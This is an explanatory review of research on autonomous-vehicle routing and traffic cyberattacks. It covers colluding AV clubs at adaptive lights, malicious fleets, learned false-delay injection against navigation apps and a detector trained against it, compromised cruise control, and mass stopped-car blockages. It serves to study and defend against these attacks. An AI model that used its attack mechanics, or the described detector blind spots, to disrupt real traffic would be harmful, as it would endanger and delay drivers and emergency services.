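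### Small groups that exploit traffic lights

Self-interest can also hurt others on a much smaller scale. At a user equilibrium, no driver can gain by changing route alone, but several might gain by changing together. Human commuters have no practical way to arrange this. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) shows how AVs that communicate could do so.

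The simulation has 15 vehicles, ten of them AVs, and two routes that meet at a traffic light. The light normally gives the short route 21 seconds of green and the long route 19, but if at least two vehicles took the long route the day before, it gives the short route 9 seconds and the long route 31.

At first every vehicle takes the short route. An AV that switched to the long route alone would lose time. But if AVs 1, 5 and 6 switch together, the light changes in their favour, and their trips shorten from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. Psarou and colleagues call such a group a "club". Most of the vehicles left on the short route lose time. AV 0, which had the quickest trip of those listed, goes from 27 seconds to 77. The average for all ten AVs rises from 48.3 to 56.6 seconds, about 17 percent.

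AV 0 can then cut its trip to 53 seconds by also moving to the long route, but that is still almost twice as long as before the club formed. After one human driver also switches, no AV has a reason to change again. AV 1 is now only one second faster than at the start, and the AVs' average is 59.9 seconds. The club's members could have foreseen some of this, but none could undo it by switching back alone.

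A club can form only where extra traffic makes a route faster, as it does here by triggering a longer green phase at the adaptive light. With fixed signals, the last club member to drive down the long route would do at least as well if the others were not there, so it could have gained by switching alone, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can.

Psarou and colleagues found possible clubs in 244 combinations of signal timing, switching threshold and number of human drivers, so the effect does not depend on one particular setting. They do not know how often it would occur in a real city. Their club leader knows in advance how long every vehicle would take under all 1,024 combinations of the AVs' choices, which is feasible with ten AVs but not with thousands. Traffic engineers could remove much of the incentive to form clubs by making the light respond less sharply to two or three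 vehicles.

### The case for monitoring and regulation

In their 2025 position paper on routing with MARL, Psarou and colleagues argue that cities should worry about AVs even while the AVs are still learning. Training in a simulator harms nobody, but no existing simulator reproduces human route choice accurately enough. Training on real roads would solve that problem, but the AVs' mistakes would harm the public.

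Learning was slow in the 22-vehicle network, where the 8,000 days of training correspond to about 22 years of commuting. Over that time, each human driver lost about 12 hours in total with the two successful algorithms and 33 to 36 hours with the other five. When the humans could also change routes, the two successful algorithms led to a worse result. Traffic drifted towards the longer route, and human trips averaged 74 to 78 seconds, up from 53 before the AVs arrived.

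The paper calls for standard benchmarks, simulators built on real data about human drivers, experiments on a wider range of networks, and caution in deployment. It also recommends tools to monitor and regulate AV routing, but does not specify what a regulator should measure or forbid. The URB benchmark, by largely the same group, has since partly met the need for standard benchmarks.

Psarou and colleagues expected that better algorithms would not speed up learning by much. Their own later work casts doubt on this, since AVs with marginal cost in their reward needed only about 100 days in the same network. A company could also avoid the problem by having its AVs follow an ordinary navigation system, which doesn't learn by trial and error on the road. The argument about simulators is more convincing. Marginal cost is itself calculated in a simulation, and if the simulated drivers don't behave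 like real ones, the AVs will learn to be considerate to the simulated drivers, which may not help real ones.

Other proposals are slightly more specific. Psarou and colleagues suggest preventing clubs by monitoring collective routing patterns for unfair differences in travel time, while protecting people's privacy. Jamróz and Kucharski mention that commercial routing services might have to disclose some details of how they work. No one has tested any of these proposals.

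### Whether an observer could recognise malice

The delay to human drivers does not reliably show whether a fleet was trained to harm them. Selfish AVs in Ingolstadt increased human drivers' travel time by 1.66 percent, about as much as a malicious fleet with a 10 percent share did at the two-route bottleneck.

Traffic counts can't show whether a fleet aims to harm others either, because the counting method by Jamróz and Kucharski needs the fleet's aim as an input. In the bottleneck example with 800 vehicles on route A and 200 on route B, the method placed a malicious fleet of 200 on A. If the city assumes that the fleet is selfish, the same counts and formulas put practically all of its vehicles on B and every human driver on A. The city could reject the selfish explanation only if it knew from other sources that many people prefer B.

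A more promising sign is an AV taking a slower route than it could have, which a selfish AV has no reason to do. A considerate AV may do so to spare others, and a disruptive or malicious one may do so to delay them. With a good simulator, a city could work out an AV's travel time and marginal cost on each available route and compare them with its choice. If an AV regularly takes a route that adds 2 minutes to its own travel time and 30 to others', its β is probably below −1/15. Jamróz and Kucharski mention inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that recovers an agent's reward from its behaviour, and note that these methods suit problems with plenty of data.

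Nobody has tried this on malicious fleets, and it would fail in some important cases. A small malicious fleet may lose no travel time, because the most harmful route is also the fastest. A badly trained AV takes slow routes by mistake, so the city would need many days of data to separate error from intent.

A fleet that maximises its market share would be the hardest to classify. It deliberately sends most of its vehicles into a jam, and on real roads, where delay rises more and more steeply with traffic, this would lengthen the average trip of independent drivers as well. The fleet would look malicious to an observer on the road, but the company's customer numbers and internal instructions would be better evidence of its motive than its routes.

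The right remedy depends on the fleet's motive. A toll equal to marginal cost gives a selfish fleet a reason to spread out, and it makes deliberate crowding more expensive for a fleet that is trying to win customers. An agent that gives no weight to its own losses would pay the toll and stay where it was. A limit on how much a fleet may shift its vehicles between routes from one day to the next would apply regardless of motive, but it would not stop a malicious fleet that stays on the same crowded route every day.

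## Learned attacks on navigation data and a detector trained against them

Tolls and limits on route switching act on vehicles, but an attacker who only falsifies travel times doesn't need any vehicles. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways false data can reach drivers and planners, including falsified location data, forged messages from vehicles and misinformation on social media. Most work on learned attacks concerns navigation apps, where thousands of drivers act on the same data.

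Such an attacker is malicious in the strict sense because it makes no trip, so it has no delay of its own to weigh against other people's.

### How a false delay becomes a real one

In an invented example, a group of 100 drivers sets out every half hour, and each driver takes one of two roads, North or South. Each road takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 10 cars in the group that use it. An app shows each group the previous group's travel time on each road, or 10 minutes if nobody used it. Normally the drivers split evenly and everyone takes 15 minutes.

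Now an attacker adds 5 false minutes to North, once, and then stops.

| Group | App shows for North | App shows for South | Drivers take | Actual trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 15 | 15 | Half each | 15 |
| 1 | 20 (false) | 15 | South | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | North | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | South | 20 |

The first group of drivers avoids a nonexistent jam on North and creates a real one on South. The second group avoids the jam on South and creates another on North. North now takes 20 minutes, the time given in the false report, so anyone who drove there to check would find the app correct. Although the attacker has already stopped, the drivers' route choices keep traffic swinging between the two roads.

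The example is exaggerated because every driver follows the app and they all react at once. If only 40 of the 100 drivers followed it and the rest stayed evenly split, South would have 70 cars and North would have 30, and the average trip would take 15.8 minutes.

Calmer drivers would still lose time if the false delay stayed in place. If they spread out until the app showed the same time for both roads, 25 cars would take North and 75 would take South. The app would show 17.5 minutes for each road, but North would actually take 12.5, and the average trip would take 16.25. Reacting well would protect drivers against malicious vehicles on two separate roads, but it doesn't protect them here because the travel times they react to are wrong.

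### An attacker that learns where to put the delay

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes software trained to find the most harmful false delays and tested on a standard model of Sioux Falls with 24 intersections and 76 one-way road segments. Actual travel times follow the standard formula for road travel time. At every intersection, each simulated driver checks the displayed times and takes the route to their destination that appears fastest.

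At every time step, the attacker can divide a fixed budget of false delay among the roads, for instance by putting all of it on one road or a little on each. The displayed time for a road is the actual time plus the false delay. The attacker's reward at each step is the number of vehicles that have not yet arrived. Added up over the simulation, this equals total travel time, so 100 vehicles that each need eight steps contribute 800.

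A single learning agent would have to set 76 numbers at every step, and far more in a bigger network. The commonly used models of Anaheim and Chicago have 914 and 2,950 road segments. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore divided the map into four districts, each with a local agent that distributes false delay among the district's roads. To keep the local agents from competing for the budget, a coordinating agent sets each district's share based on how many vehicles it contains and how many are about to choose a road.

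Each local agent is rewarded for the number of vehicles in its own district, while the coordinator is rewarded for the number in the whole network. These rewards can conflict, because a local agent could earn more by drawing traffic from a neighboring district, which would not necessarily increase delay across the network. The coordinator can reduce that district's budget if this happens, but it can't change the local agent's objective.

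The trained attacker raised the total travel time of all drivers by as much as 50 percent, but the effect depended heavily on the budget. With the smallest of the four budgets tested, a sixth of the largest, the charted totals for every method lie between about 2.95 and 3.1 million, a spread of only about 5 percent. Eghtesad and colleagues also say their method performs 10 to 50 percent better depending on the budget, but do not make clear whether the comparison is with normal traffic or with simpler attacks. They used a single random seed and reported only the training settings that worked best, so 50 percent shows what such an attack can do in this model and may not be typical.

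### When a false delay shortens trips

One of the simpler attacks spread the false delay across roads in proportion to the number of vehicles whose fastest route used each one. At the smallest budget, this attack lowered total travel time below normal, because some drivers left roads that were usually congested.

Pigou's example, in which selfish drivers all take the narrow road and travel for an hour, shows how this can happen. If an app adds a false half hour to that road, drivers leave it until the displayed time equals the hour on the wide road. Half of them remain, which is the system optimum, and the average trip falls to 45 minutes. The false half hour works like a toll equal to the marginal cost. A larger false delay undoes some of the benefit, but at worst it empties the narrow road and every trip takes an hour again.

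An attacker who only exaggerates existing jams may therefore help drivers. To cause harm, the attacker has to send traffic to the places where extra vehicles do the most damage, and those places depend on the whole network and change from minute to minute. This is presumably why learning gave the attacker such an advantage at larger budgets.

### A detector that sees the same false numbers

In 2026, three of the four researchers behind the attack model followed it with a detector whose only decision at each time step is whether to raise an alarm. In the model, an alarm ends the attack at once.

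The detector has much less information than the attacker. The attacker receives the location and destination of every vehicle, and the capacity and empty-road travel time of every road. The detector receives only the travel times that drivers see, including the false ones, and a record of the last few steps.

Unusual travel times alone don't reveal an attack. In the two-road example, the first group sees a false time of 20 minutes for North, and the second group later sees a true time of 20 minutes for South. Both are 5 minutes above normal. An alarm when the false time appears would prevent the jam, but by the time the second group sees the true one, there would be no false data left to remove. The detector therefore has to recognise an attack early, from the order in which delays appear across the network.

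The detector could catch every attack by always raising the alarm, so the researchers penalized it for each false alarm. Otherwise, its reward is the opposite of the attacker's, so it loses a point for each vehicle still on the road. The game between them is therefore close to zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The researchers argue that the penalty doesn't disturb this, because it depends only on the detector's behaviour. That seems slightly too strong. The training reward applies the penalty only in steps without an attack, and the attacker influences which steps those are. An attacker that pauses can turn a correct suspicion into a false alarm.

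### Retraining each side against the other's past

Training the attacker and the detector in the obvious way, by letting each respond to the other's latest policy, may never end. An invented example shows why. Suppose the attacker can choose between a loud attack, which adds large delays quickly, and a quiet one, which adds small delays over a long time. A lenient detector catches only the loud attack, while a strict one catches both but also raises false alarms on ordinary days. The first two columns of numbers give the hours of extra travel caused by each attack, and the last gives the harm from false alarms in equivalent hours.

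| Detector | Loud attack | Quiet attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | 15 |

Without a detector, the attacker learns the loud attack. The best response is a lenient detector, since a strict one would lose 15 hours and gain nothing. The attacker then learns the quiet attack, and the detector becomes strict. This makes the quiet attack useless, so the attacker returns to the loud one, the detector no longer has a reason to be strict, and the cycle repeats. Learning agents in traffic also have to adapt to behavior that keeps changing.

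The 2026 work uses a method called policy-space response oracles, which keeps every earlier policy:

1. Start with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm.
2. Train a new attacker against the current mix of stored detectors.
3. Train a new detector against the current mix of stored attackers.
4. Let every stored attacker play every stored detector, enter the results in a table, and calculate the mix for each side that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its own mix.
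5. Repeat from step 2 until neither side can train a policy that beats the other's mix.

In the example, the process stops when the detector is strict 60 percent of the time and the attacker chooses the quiet attack 30 percent of the time. Either attack then causes 20 hours of extra travel on average, so the attacker cannot cause more by switching between them. The total loss, including false alarms, is 29 hours whether the detector is lenient or strict, so changing how often it is strict would not reduce the loss.

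If the penalty for a false alarm were 30 hours instead of 15, the detector would be strict just as often, but the attacker would choose the quiet attack twice as often. Strictness stops being worthwhile only when the penalty rises above 50 hours. The detector is then always lenient, and the attacker gets its 50 hours from the quiet attack every time.

The researchers trained both sides' policies, which are neural networks, with proximal policy optimisation, the single-agent version of the MAPPO algorithm used in Cologne. The process is certain to reach an equilibrium if each side finds its best possible reply every time, but a learning algorithm finds only a good one. If training fails to improve on the current mix, there may be no better policy, or the algorithm may have missed it. The researchers found that a few rounds were enough in practice.

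### Results on three networks

The experiments used the Sioux Falls network and two artificial networks generated at random to resemble real streets. The defence was compared with no detection and with an anomaly detector that learns the usual pattern of travel times and raises an alarm when recent times are too improbable. The attack was compared with the simple proportional attack from 2024 and with random false delays concentrated in one district.

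| Network | Intersections | Roads | Excess travel time with the detector | Detector's lead over the best alternative defence | Attacker's lead over the best alternative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial | 6 | 16 | 35% | 4% | 19% |
| Larger artificial | 20 | 55 | 24% | 34% | 11% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 38% | 14% | 22% |

The paper's wording for the excess travel time is inconsistent. In the results, the detector limits the excess "by" 35, 24 and 38 percent, but in the conclusion it limits the excess "to" 34 percent. If "by" is correct, the detector removes about a third of the excess, whereas if "to" is correct, trips under attack still take about a third longer than normal. The figures come from comparing traffic under attack, with the detector running, to traffic with no attack. This fits "to", so the table uses that reading.

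On that reading, an attack would still make every trip in Sioux Falls 38 percent longer despite the detector. That would be a serious disruption, so "robust" here clearly does not mean safe. The increase would also be far more than the 5.43 percent that malicious vehicles caused in Csömör, although the two networks and the two kinds of attacker are too different for a direct comparison. The best alternative did worse, leaving trips in Sioux Falls nearly 60 percent longer than normal if the detector's 14 percent lead refers to total travel time.

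The lead over other defences also varies, from 4 percent in the smallest network to 34 percent in the next, and three networks are too few to explain why. Each comparison used 64 test runs, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.0002). Chance in the test runs is therefore unlikely to explain them, but they are little evidence of whether retraining would give the same lead.

The simulation stops after a fixed number of steps, and a vehicle that hasn't arrived by then adds no further delay. This limits the damage that an attack can appear to do. The most severe attacks, especially those with no defence against them, may therefore cause more delay than the measured totals, and the detector's benefit may also be larger than measured.

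### An all-seeing attacker and an alarm that always works

No real attacker knows the position and destination of every vehicle in a city, but assuming one does is a safe way to design a defence. A fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can, so a detector that limits the damage from the first also limits it from the second. Yu and colleagues object that planning for the worst case often leads to overly cautious defences. A detector trained against an unrealistically well-informed attacker may raise more false alarms than a city would need to accept.

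The safety margin covers only the kind of attack that the model allows, in which the attacker can make roads look slower than they are but not faster. The detector never trained against attacks that hide a real jam so that more drivers join it.

The assumption about the alarm favours the defence much more. A real alarm would reach an operator, who would have to decide whether to believe it and then find out which data are false. The detector doesn't help find the false data, since it signals only that an attack is happening, not where. The operator could stop using live data, but drivers would then lose true warnings along with the false ones, and the real jams would remain. In the two-road example, an alarm after the first group had left would come too late to stop the swings.

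The results consist only of total travel times, so they don't show how often the detector raised false alarms on ordinary days. They also all come from a single value of the penalty. Before buying such a system, a city would want to know its false alarm rate and how its performance changes with the penalty.

Ordinary days in the simulation also differ very little. The researchers varied the number of vehicles on each trip by 0.05 percent, according to the description of the experiments. The 2024 model used a factor of 0.05, or 5 percent, so the smaller figure may be an error. Even a 5 percent variation does not represent accidents, roadworks, football matches or snow. These cause sudden delays in unexpected places, much as an attack does, so a detector trained without them might mistake them for one.

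Network size is the other obstacle. At the published training speeds, one round of training for both sides takes a little over two hours on the smallest network and about ten hours on Sioux Falls. Ten rounds on Sioux Falls take about four days on a workstation that can run 128 simulations at once, and Chicago's network has almost forty times as many roads as Sioux Falls. The 2026 attacker also lacks the district agents that Eghtesad and colleagues introduced in 2024 to handle large networks. On a city-sized map, an attacker with district agents might find attacks that never came up when the detector was trained against the simpler attacker.

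All the simulated drivers trust the displayed times, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be on real roads, where commuters know their usual route and some don't use an app. There is some evidence that false information changes people's choices. Eghtesad and colleagues cite a survey of about 3,300 people on fake text messages and road signs, which led to an estimate of up to 5,000 additional vehicles on major roads in Chicago. People may choose differently on the way to work than they do in a survey.

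### Trusted sensors

Telling false delays from real ones is the detector's hardest task, and independent measurements would make it unnecessary. Yu and colleagues study where to take such measurements. Their traffic planner routes some of the vehicles but relies on reports for the amount of other traffic, and an attacker may have falsified those reports. The planner can check a limited number of areas with trusted sensors, such as surveillance drones that can't stay in the air all day.

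The main idea is that the planner only needs to distinguish between attacks that call for different routes. For example, if all its vehicles travel through the south of the city, it doesn't need to identify which northern district has false data.

The method first calculates the best routes for each possible attack and groups the attacks that lead to similar routes. It then selects sensor areas where measurements best distinguish the groups, prioritizing the pair that is hardest to tell apart. Once the sensors are in place, the planner compares their readings with the reports, calculates the probability of each attack, and chooses routes accordingly.

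Yu and colleagues tested this on the Anaheim network, which covers 27 postcode areas. They considered 27 attacks, each falsifying the traffic in one area. The attacks fell into five groups, with most in a single large group because they didn't affect the best routes. Sensors in five areas brought travel costs close to the optimum. Sensors in randomly chosen areas could leave costs much higher, depending on the attack.

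The encouraging result of five out of 27 comes from an easy case. The planner had only eight possible routes, between two pairs of places, so most of the city was irrelevant. With trips in every direction, many more areas would matter. The false reports were also easy to catch. As published, the average false increase is 30 times the capacity of each road affected, which a simple plausibility check would reject without any sensors.

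The planner also starts with a complete list of possible attacks and the typical size of each. Yu and colleagues acknowledge leaving out attacks coordinated across several roads, which are the kind a learning attacker produces. On all three networks in the 2026 experiments, random false delays in one district, modelled on those of Yu and colleagues, did less damage than the learned attack.

When a sensor measures traffic matters as much as where. In the two-road example, a sensor on North would expose the attack when the first group sets out, because the road is clear while the app shows a jam. A sensor on South would match the app at that point, and half an hour later both sensors would. A city could perhaps use a detector that reacts early to decide when to send its drones, which could then check whether the alarm was justified and locate the false data.

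### Berlin and Moscow

People have already created false traffic data and real jams without learning software. In the best-known case, a work of art, Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed heavy traffic on a street that had none (ABC News, *Artist tricks Google Maps into recording traffic jam with 99 cellphones*, 2020). He staged it in summer 2019 and made the result public in February 2020, according to The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones*.

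In Vice's *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon*, Weckert said his virtual traffic could cause a real jam "somewhere else in the city". The simulations use the same mechanism, although nobody seems to have measured whether drivers in Berlin actually changed their routes. The demonstration shows that false data could reach the map at that time, but provides no evidence of how much delay would follow.

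On 1 September 2022, attackers caused a real traffic jam in Moscow by placing false bulk orders with the ride service Yandex Taxi. The orders sent several dozen drivers to the Fili district, beside the avenue Kutuzovsky Prospekt. Newsweek reported that the company had confirmed the attack to the Russian edition of Forbes. The company said it had stopped the orders and fixed the weakness behind them, but by then the taxis were already stuck in traffic. Nobody claimed responsibility, so the motive remains unknown.

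The Moscow attack used false taxi orders, not false travel times. A detector that looks for false delays would have found none, because the resulting traffic jam was real. The taxi company could more easily have noticed the attack, since it could see dozens of orders for the same place arriving at once.

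## A few vehicles that brake or stop on the highway

The taxis in Moscow held up traffic by standing in the way. A vehicle on a highway can have a similar effect just by braking, because every driver behind has to react to the one in front. This delay travels backwards along a single road, whereas in Csömör malicious vehicles probably delayed people on other routes by using their priority at junctions.

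Most of the vehicles in this research follow fixed rules, such as braking at random moments or stopping dead. Because they are not trained, they provide no evidence of what learning would add, but they do show how small a share of traffic can cause harm. In most of the scenarios, an intruder controls other people's cars and can therefore ignore the delay to those cars as completely as a malicious agent would.

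### How a small slowdown grows

When a driver slows down briefly, the driver behind reacts a moment later, after the gap has shrunk, and has to slow down a little more to restore it. If everyone does this, the slowdown deepens as it passes back through the line. Somebody far behind may have to stop long after the first driver has returned to normal speed. A line of cars is string stable if small speed changes shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if they grow.

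Unstable traffic can jam without an attacker. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) describes an experiment in which small deviations from steady driving grew into stop-and-go waves, and a later experiment in which a single automated vehicle removed such waves.

Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, use a standard condition for string stability. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed on an open road and keeps its distance from a slower car ahead. The condition describes such a car by three numbers:

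- β1 is the change in its acceleration for each extra metre of gap.
- β2 is the change for each metre per second by which the car in front is faster.
- β3 is the change for each metre per second of its own speed. It is negative, because a car accelerates less the faster it is already going.

The line is string stable if

λ2 = (β1/β3³) · (β3²/2 − β2β3 − β1) < 0

The fraction is always negative, so the condition holds whenever the second bracket is positive:

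β3²/2 − β2β3 > β1

A car fails this test if it responds strongly to the gap but weakly to the speed of the car in front. It keeps accelerating to close a large gap even after the car ahead has started to slow, and then has to brake harder.

The cruise control that Wang and colleagues simulate has β1 = 0.05, β2 = 0.10 and β3 = −0.125. The left side is then about 0.020, well below 0.05, so the line is unstable even without an attack. The same three numbers determine how fast a disturbance grows. Suppose the first car's speed rises and falls by 2 km/h every 40 seconds. The speed of each car behind it then varies about 20 percent more than that of the car in front. With β2 = 0.40, the left side would be 0.058, and each car's speed would vary about 7 percent less than that of the car in front.

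| Car | Speed swing with β2 = 0.10 (km/h) | Speed swing with β2 = 0.40 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| First car | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1st follower | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 5th follower | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 10th follower | 13.0 | 1.0 |

In the unstable line, the calculated speed swings exceed 80 km/h by the 20th follower. The calculation is valid only for small changes, so this figure is not a prediction, but a real line would probably contain a stop-and-go wave by that point.

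Mixed traffic can be close to the point where disturbances start to grow. If each human driver reduced the swing by 5 percent (an invented figure), disturbances would shrink slowly when one car in five had the unstable cruise control, but grow when one in four had it.

Real cruise control seems to amplify changes in speed from one car to the next. Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy*, cite tests in which no commercially available system was string stable. The type of car also matters. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) simulates ten cars on a ring road, five of them with cruise control. When those five had combustion engines, the variation in speed nearly doubled within a minute without any attack. When they were electric, it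 stayed flat. An experiment on compromised cars therefore needs a comparison run with the same cars and no attack.

An intruder can add to the problem by starting more waves or by changing how cars respond, so that existing waves grow faster. Wang and colleagues simulated the second kind of attack with 40 vehicles on a ring, four of them compromised. The waves grew when the attack made those four drive more aggressively, and cars collided when it made them more aggressive still. But making the four more cautious left traffic smoother than it was with no attack. Interference helps traffic if it happens to correct an existing fault, as the small false delays in Sioux Falls did when they shortened trips.

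### Compromised cruise control in 1 to 4 percent of traffic

Gunter and colleagues studied the first kind, in which compromised cars start waves by braking at random moments. They simulated one direction of traffic on 3 kilometres of a real US interstate with four to five lanes, on-ramps and off-ramps. A fifth of the vehicles had cruise control, and between 5 and 20 percent of those were compromised, or 1 to 4 percent of all traffic. The compromised cars drove normally most of the time. Each simulation covered 100 minutes and used one of three congestion levels and one of three braking strengths.

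| Congestion | Average speed | Vehicles getting through | Highest estimated cost to drivers, per km and hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lower, but only with the strongest braking | Mostly unchanged | $36 |
| Medium | Up to 7% lower, with the strongest braking | Mostly unchanged | $307 |
| High | No clear change | Up to 3% fewer | $434 |

In light traffic, the gaps between cars absorb most slowdowns before they spread. In medium traffic, a slowdown has enough cars behind it to grow, and traffic is still flowing freely enough to be disrupted. The strongest braking did more damage as the share of compromised cars rose.

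A 7 percent loss of speed makes a trip take about 7.5 percent longer. That is a greater delay than malicious vehicles caused in Csömör, where they made up a far larger share of the traffic. A highway stretch and a town are too different to compare exactly, but a car that brakes in dense traffic seems able to delay far more people than one that takes an inconvenient route.

The result for heavy traffic is harder to interpret, because all three strengths of braking appeared to reduce the number of vehicles getting through, at worst by almost 300 an hour, but average speed did not clearly fall. Gunter and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The simulations vary at random, and there may have been too few to detect an effect. Dense traffic also already has waves, so a few more may make little difference. Finally, if fewer vehicles get through, the road may become less crowded and the remaining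 drivers may go faster. Much of the delay would then fall on drivers queuing outside the simulated stretch, who are not counted in the average speed.

The cost estimates are based on $14 per hour of a driver's time, so $434 means that drivers together lose about 31 hours per kilometre of road every hour. The estimated cost is highest in heavy traffic because so many people are on the road. But each estimate uses the most harmful attack at that level of congestion, and if the results vary a lot at random, picking the worst one exaggerates the cost.

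The researchers also tested a production car on a closed road, and it responded to false braking commands by slowing to a stop. This shows that the car would respond as they assumed in the simulation, but not that anyone could take over thousands of cars. The simulation also leaves out drivers, who might switch off a cruise control that kept braking for no reason.

### When stopped cars block every lane

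*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) considers a cruder event, in which many connected vehicles stop suddenly at the same moment and stay stopped.

Stopped cars can halt traffic by clogging the road or by blocking it completely. In clogging, other drivers can still get past but have to slow down and merge, so a queue builds up behind the obstacle. The queue takes time to form and depends on how many cars are still arriving, as it does after an ordinary breakdown. In a complete blockage, stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for anyone to steer between them, and flow past that point drops to zero at once, even if only one car is trying to get through. Physicists call this percolation, the point at which scattered pieces link up into an unbroken chain.

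On a simulated three-lane road, traffic almost always either kept moving at a much lower rate or stopped altogether. It stopped in about 85 percent of the simulations, but these ranged from no compromised vehicles to all vehicles compromised, so that figure is not a forecast. The outcome depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre and hardly at all on the amount of other traffic, which suggests that the stopped cars blocked the road rather than causing congestion.

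Vivek and colleagues derive the probability of a blockage from geometry alone:

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((L·ρ)^ℓ)

Here L is the length of the road, ℓ the number of lanes and ρ the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s, set at 14 metres, is how far apart two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes must be for a third to pass between them.

On a two-lane road 1 kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs that could form a barrier. Each pair has a 2.8 percent chance of being too close together. The chance that all 36 leave room is 0.972 to the power of 36, or about 36 percent, so the road is blocked with a probability of 64 percent. Doubling the number of stopped cars creates four times as many pairs, which is why the risk rises so steeply. The formula gives these values for a 1-kilometre road:

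| Stopped cars per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

Six stopped cars per kilometre in each lane is less than 5 percent of the vehicles in bumper-to-bumper traffic. The formula closely matched the simulations, including when Vivek and colleagues used the recorded positions of real vehicles on US roads. A third lane makes a blockage much less likely because it then takes three badly placed cars to form a barrier. A longer road is more likely to be blocked somewhere.

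The researchers then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas lost their connection to the rest of the city. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces of similar size, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Above about 20, almost every street was blocked.

Thirteen is about 30 percent of all vehicles in moderate traffic, or 10 percent of the number that would fit on Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, so a handful of vehicles can close a road but not a whole city. Smaller attacks could still do serious local damage. In one simulated case, 2,500 stopped vehicles spread across Manhattan happened to block more than 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Other simulations on a Manhattan-like grid showed ordinary clogging below the threshold.

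The city threshold is probably somewhat too low, because the formula gives a single-lane street a 100 percent probability of blockage as soon as ρ is above zero. At one stopped car per kilometre, a 100-metre street has only about a one in ten chance of containing a stopped car. The error is smaller at 13 per kilometre, since about three in four such streets would contain one.

The difference between clogging and blockage matters for emergency planning. If traffic is only clogging, police have time to divert drivers, and an ambulance can still get through. After a blockage, nothing gets through until somebody moves the cars. New York's accident records offer little guidance because they show at most about 30 simultaneous crashes, far below the threshold.

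Vivek and colleagues propose limiting how many vehicles one intrusion can reach. Each of the four largest manufacturers accounts for about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. By their estimate, a rush-hour attack on all the cars of one manufacturer would have a more than 40 percent chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network, and an attack on two would have a more than 95 percent chance. If connected cars instead used 20 separate communication networks, each serving 5 percent of them, an intrusion into one would have a less than 10 percent chance of breaking up the road network. However, the same attack might compromise all 20 communication networks if they ran the same faulty software.

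### Finding the car that started the wave

A stopped car is easy to find, but a car that brakes only occasionally is harder to identify. The detector for navigation data had to distinguish false delays from real ones. Here every slowdown is real, and the detector must identify which vehicle caused it.

Gunter and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the speeds of vehicles in normal traffic, as a phone's GPS would record them, and flagged any vehicle whose speeds it reproduced poorly. This detector missed most compromised cars whose braking resembled ordinary driving. With the strongest braking in medium traffic, it caught 2.4 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other vehicles. On a highway with 100,000 vehicles a day, 4 percent of them compromised, it would flag about 2,000 cars. Fewer than 100 of those would be compromised, so a flagged car would be only slightly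 more likely to be compromised than one picked at random.

The detector did flag cars that braked extremely hard, but it also flagged the cars stuck behind them, because their speed records were much the same. An investigator with data on every vehicle could look for the one at the front of the group, but if only half the vehicles are recorded, the culprit might not be among them. Gunter and colleagues therefore recommend observing all traffic, for instance with overhead cameras, as well as making the cars' software more secure. They concede that full observation could be very expensive, and it would also record everybody's movements.

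Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, report better results with a detector that also learns only from normal driving, but receives each car's acceleration and its distance from the car in front as well as its speed. It identified compromised cars more accurately than the other neural networks in the comparison. The additional data may explain part of the difference from the GPS detector, since the distance helps to distinguish a driver who brakes for a reason from one who brakes on an open road. But the two groups simulated different attacks and traffic, so the results don't show how much the distance data help.

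### Taking control back from a compromised car

A car can monitor itself more easily than a road authority can monitor every car. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that records the normal driving range of the three sensitivities from the stability condition, β1, β2 and β3. If any of them leaves its range, a separate controller, trained to imitate normal driving, estimates the true situation from recent readings and takes over the car's speed.

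The researchers tested this on a ring road with five human drivers and one car with cruise control, which they attacked for 30 seconds at a time. They measured the ratio of the variation in the car's speed to the variation in the speed of the car in front. Without an attack the ratio was 0.497, so the car halved the disturbances it received. Under the six attacks it ranged from 0.01 to 19.9. The lowest value came from an attack that froze the car's speed reading, which made it drive more evenly than normal. The highest value exaggerates the disturbance, because the car in front hardly varies its speed in steady traffic and almost any disturbance produces a large ratio.

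The trigger worked in all ten test runs for each attack. It took less than a tenth of a second in five cases and almost nine seconds on average for the frozen reading. With the recovery controller, the ratio stayed between 0.34 and 0.78 and the smallest gap to the car in front was within 0.3 metres of its normal value, so the car went back to damping waves.

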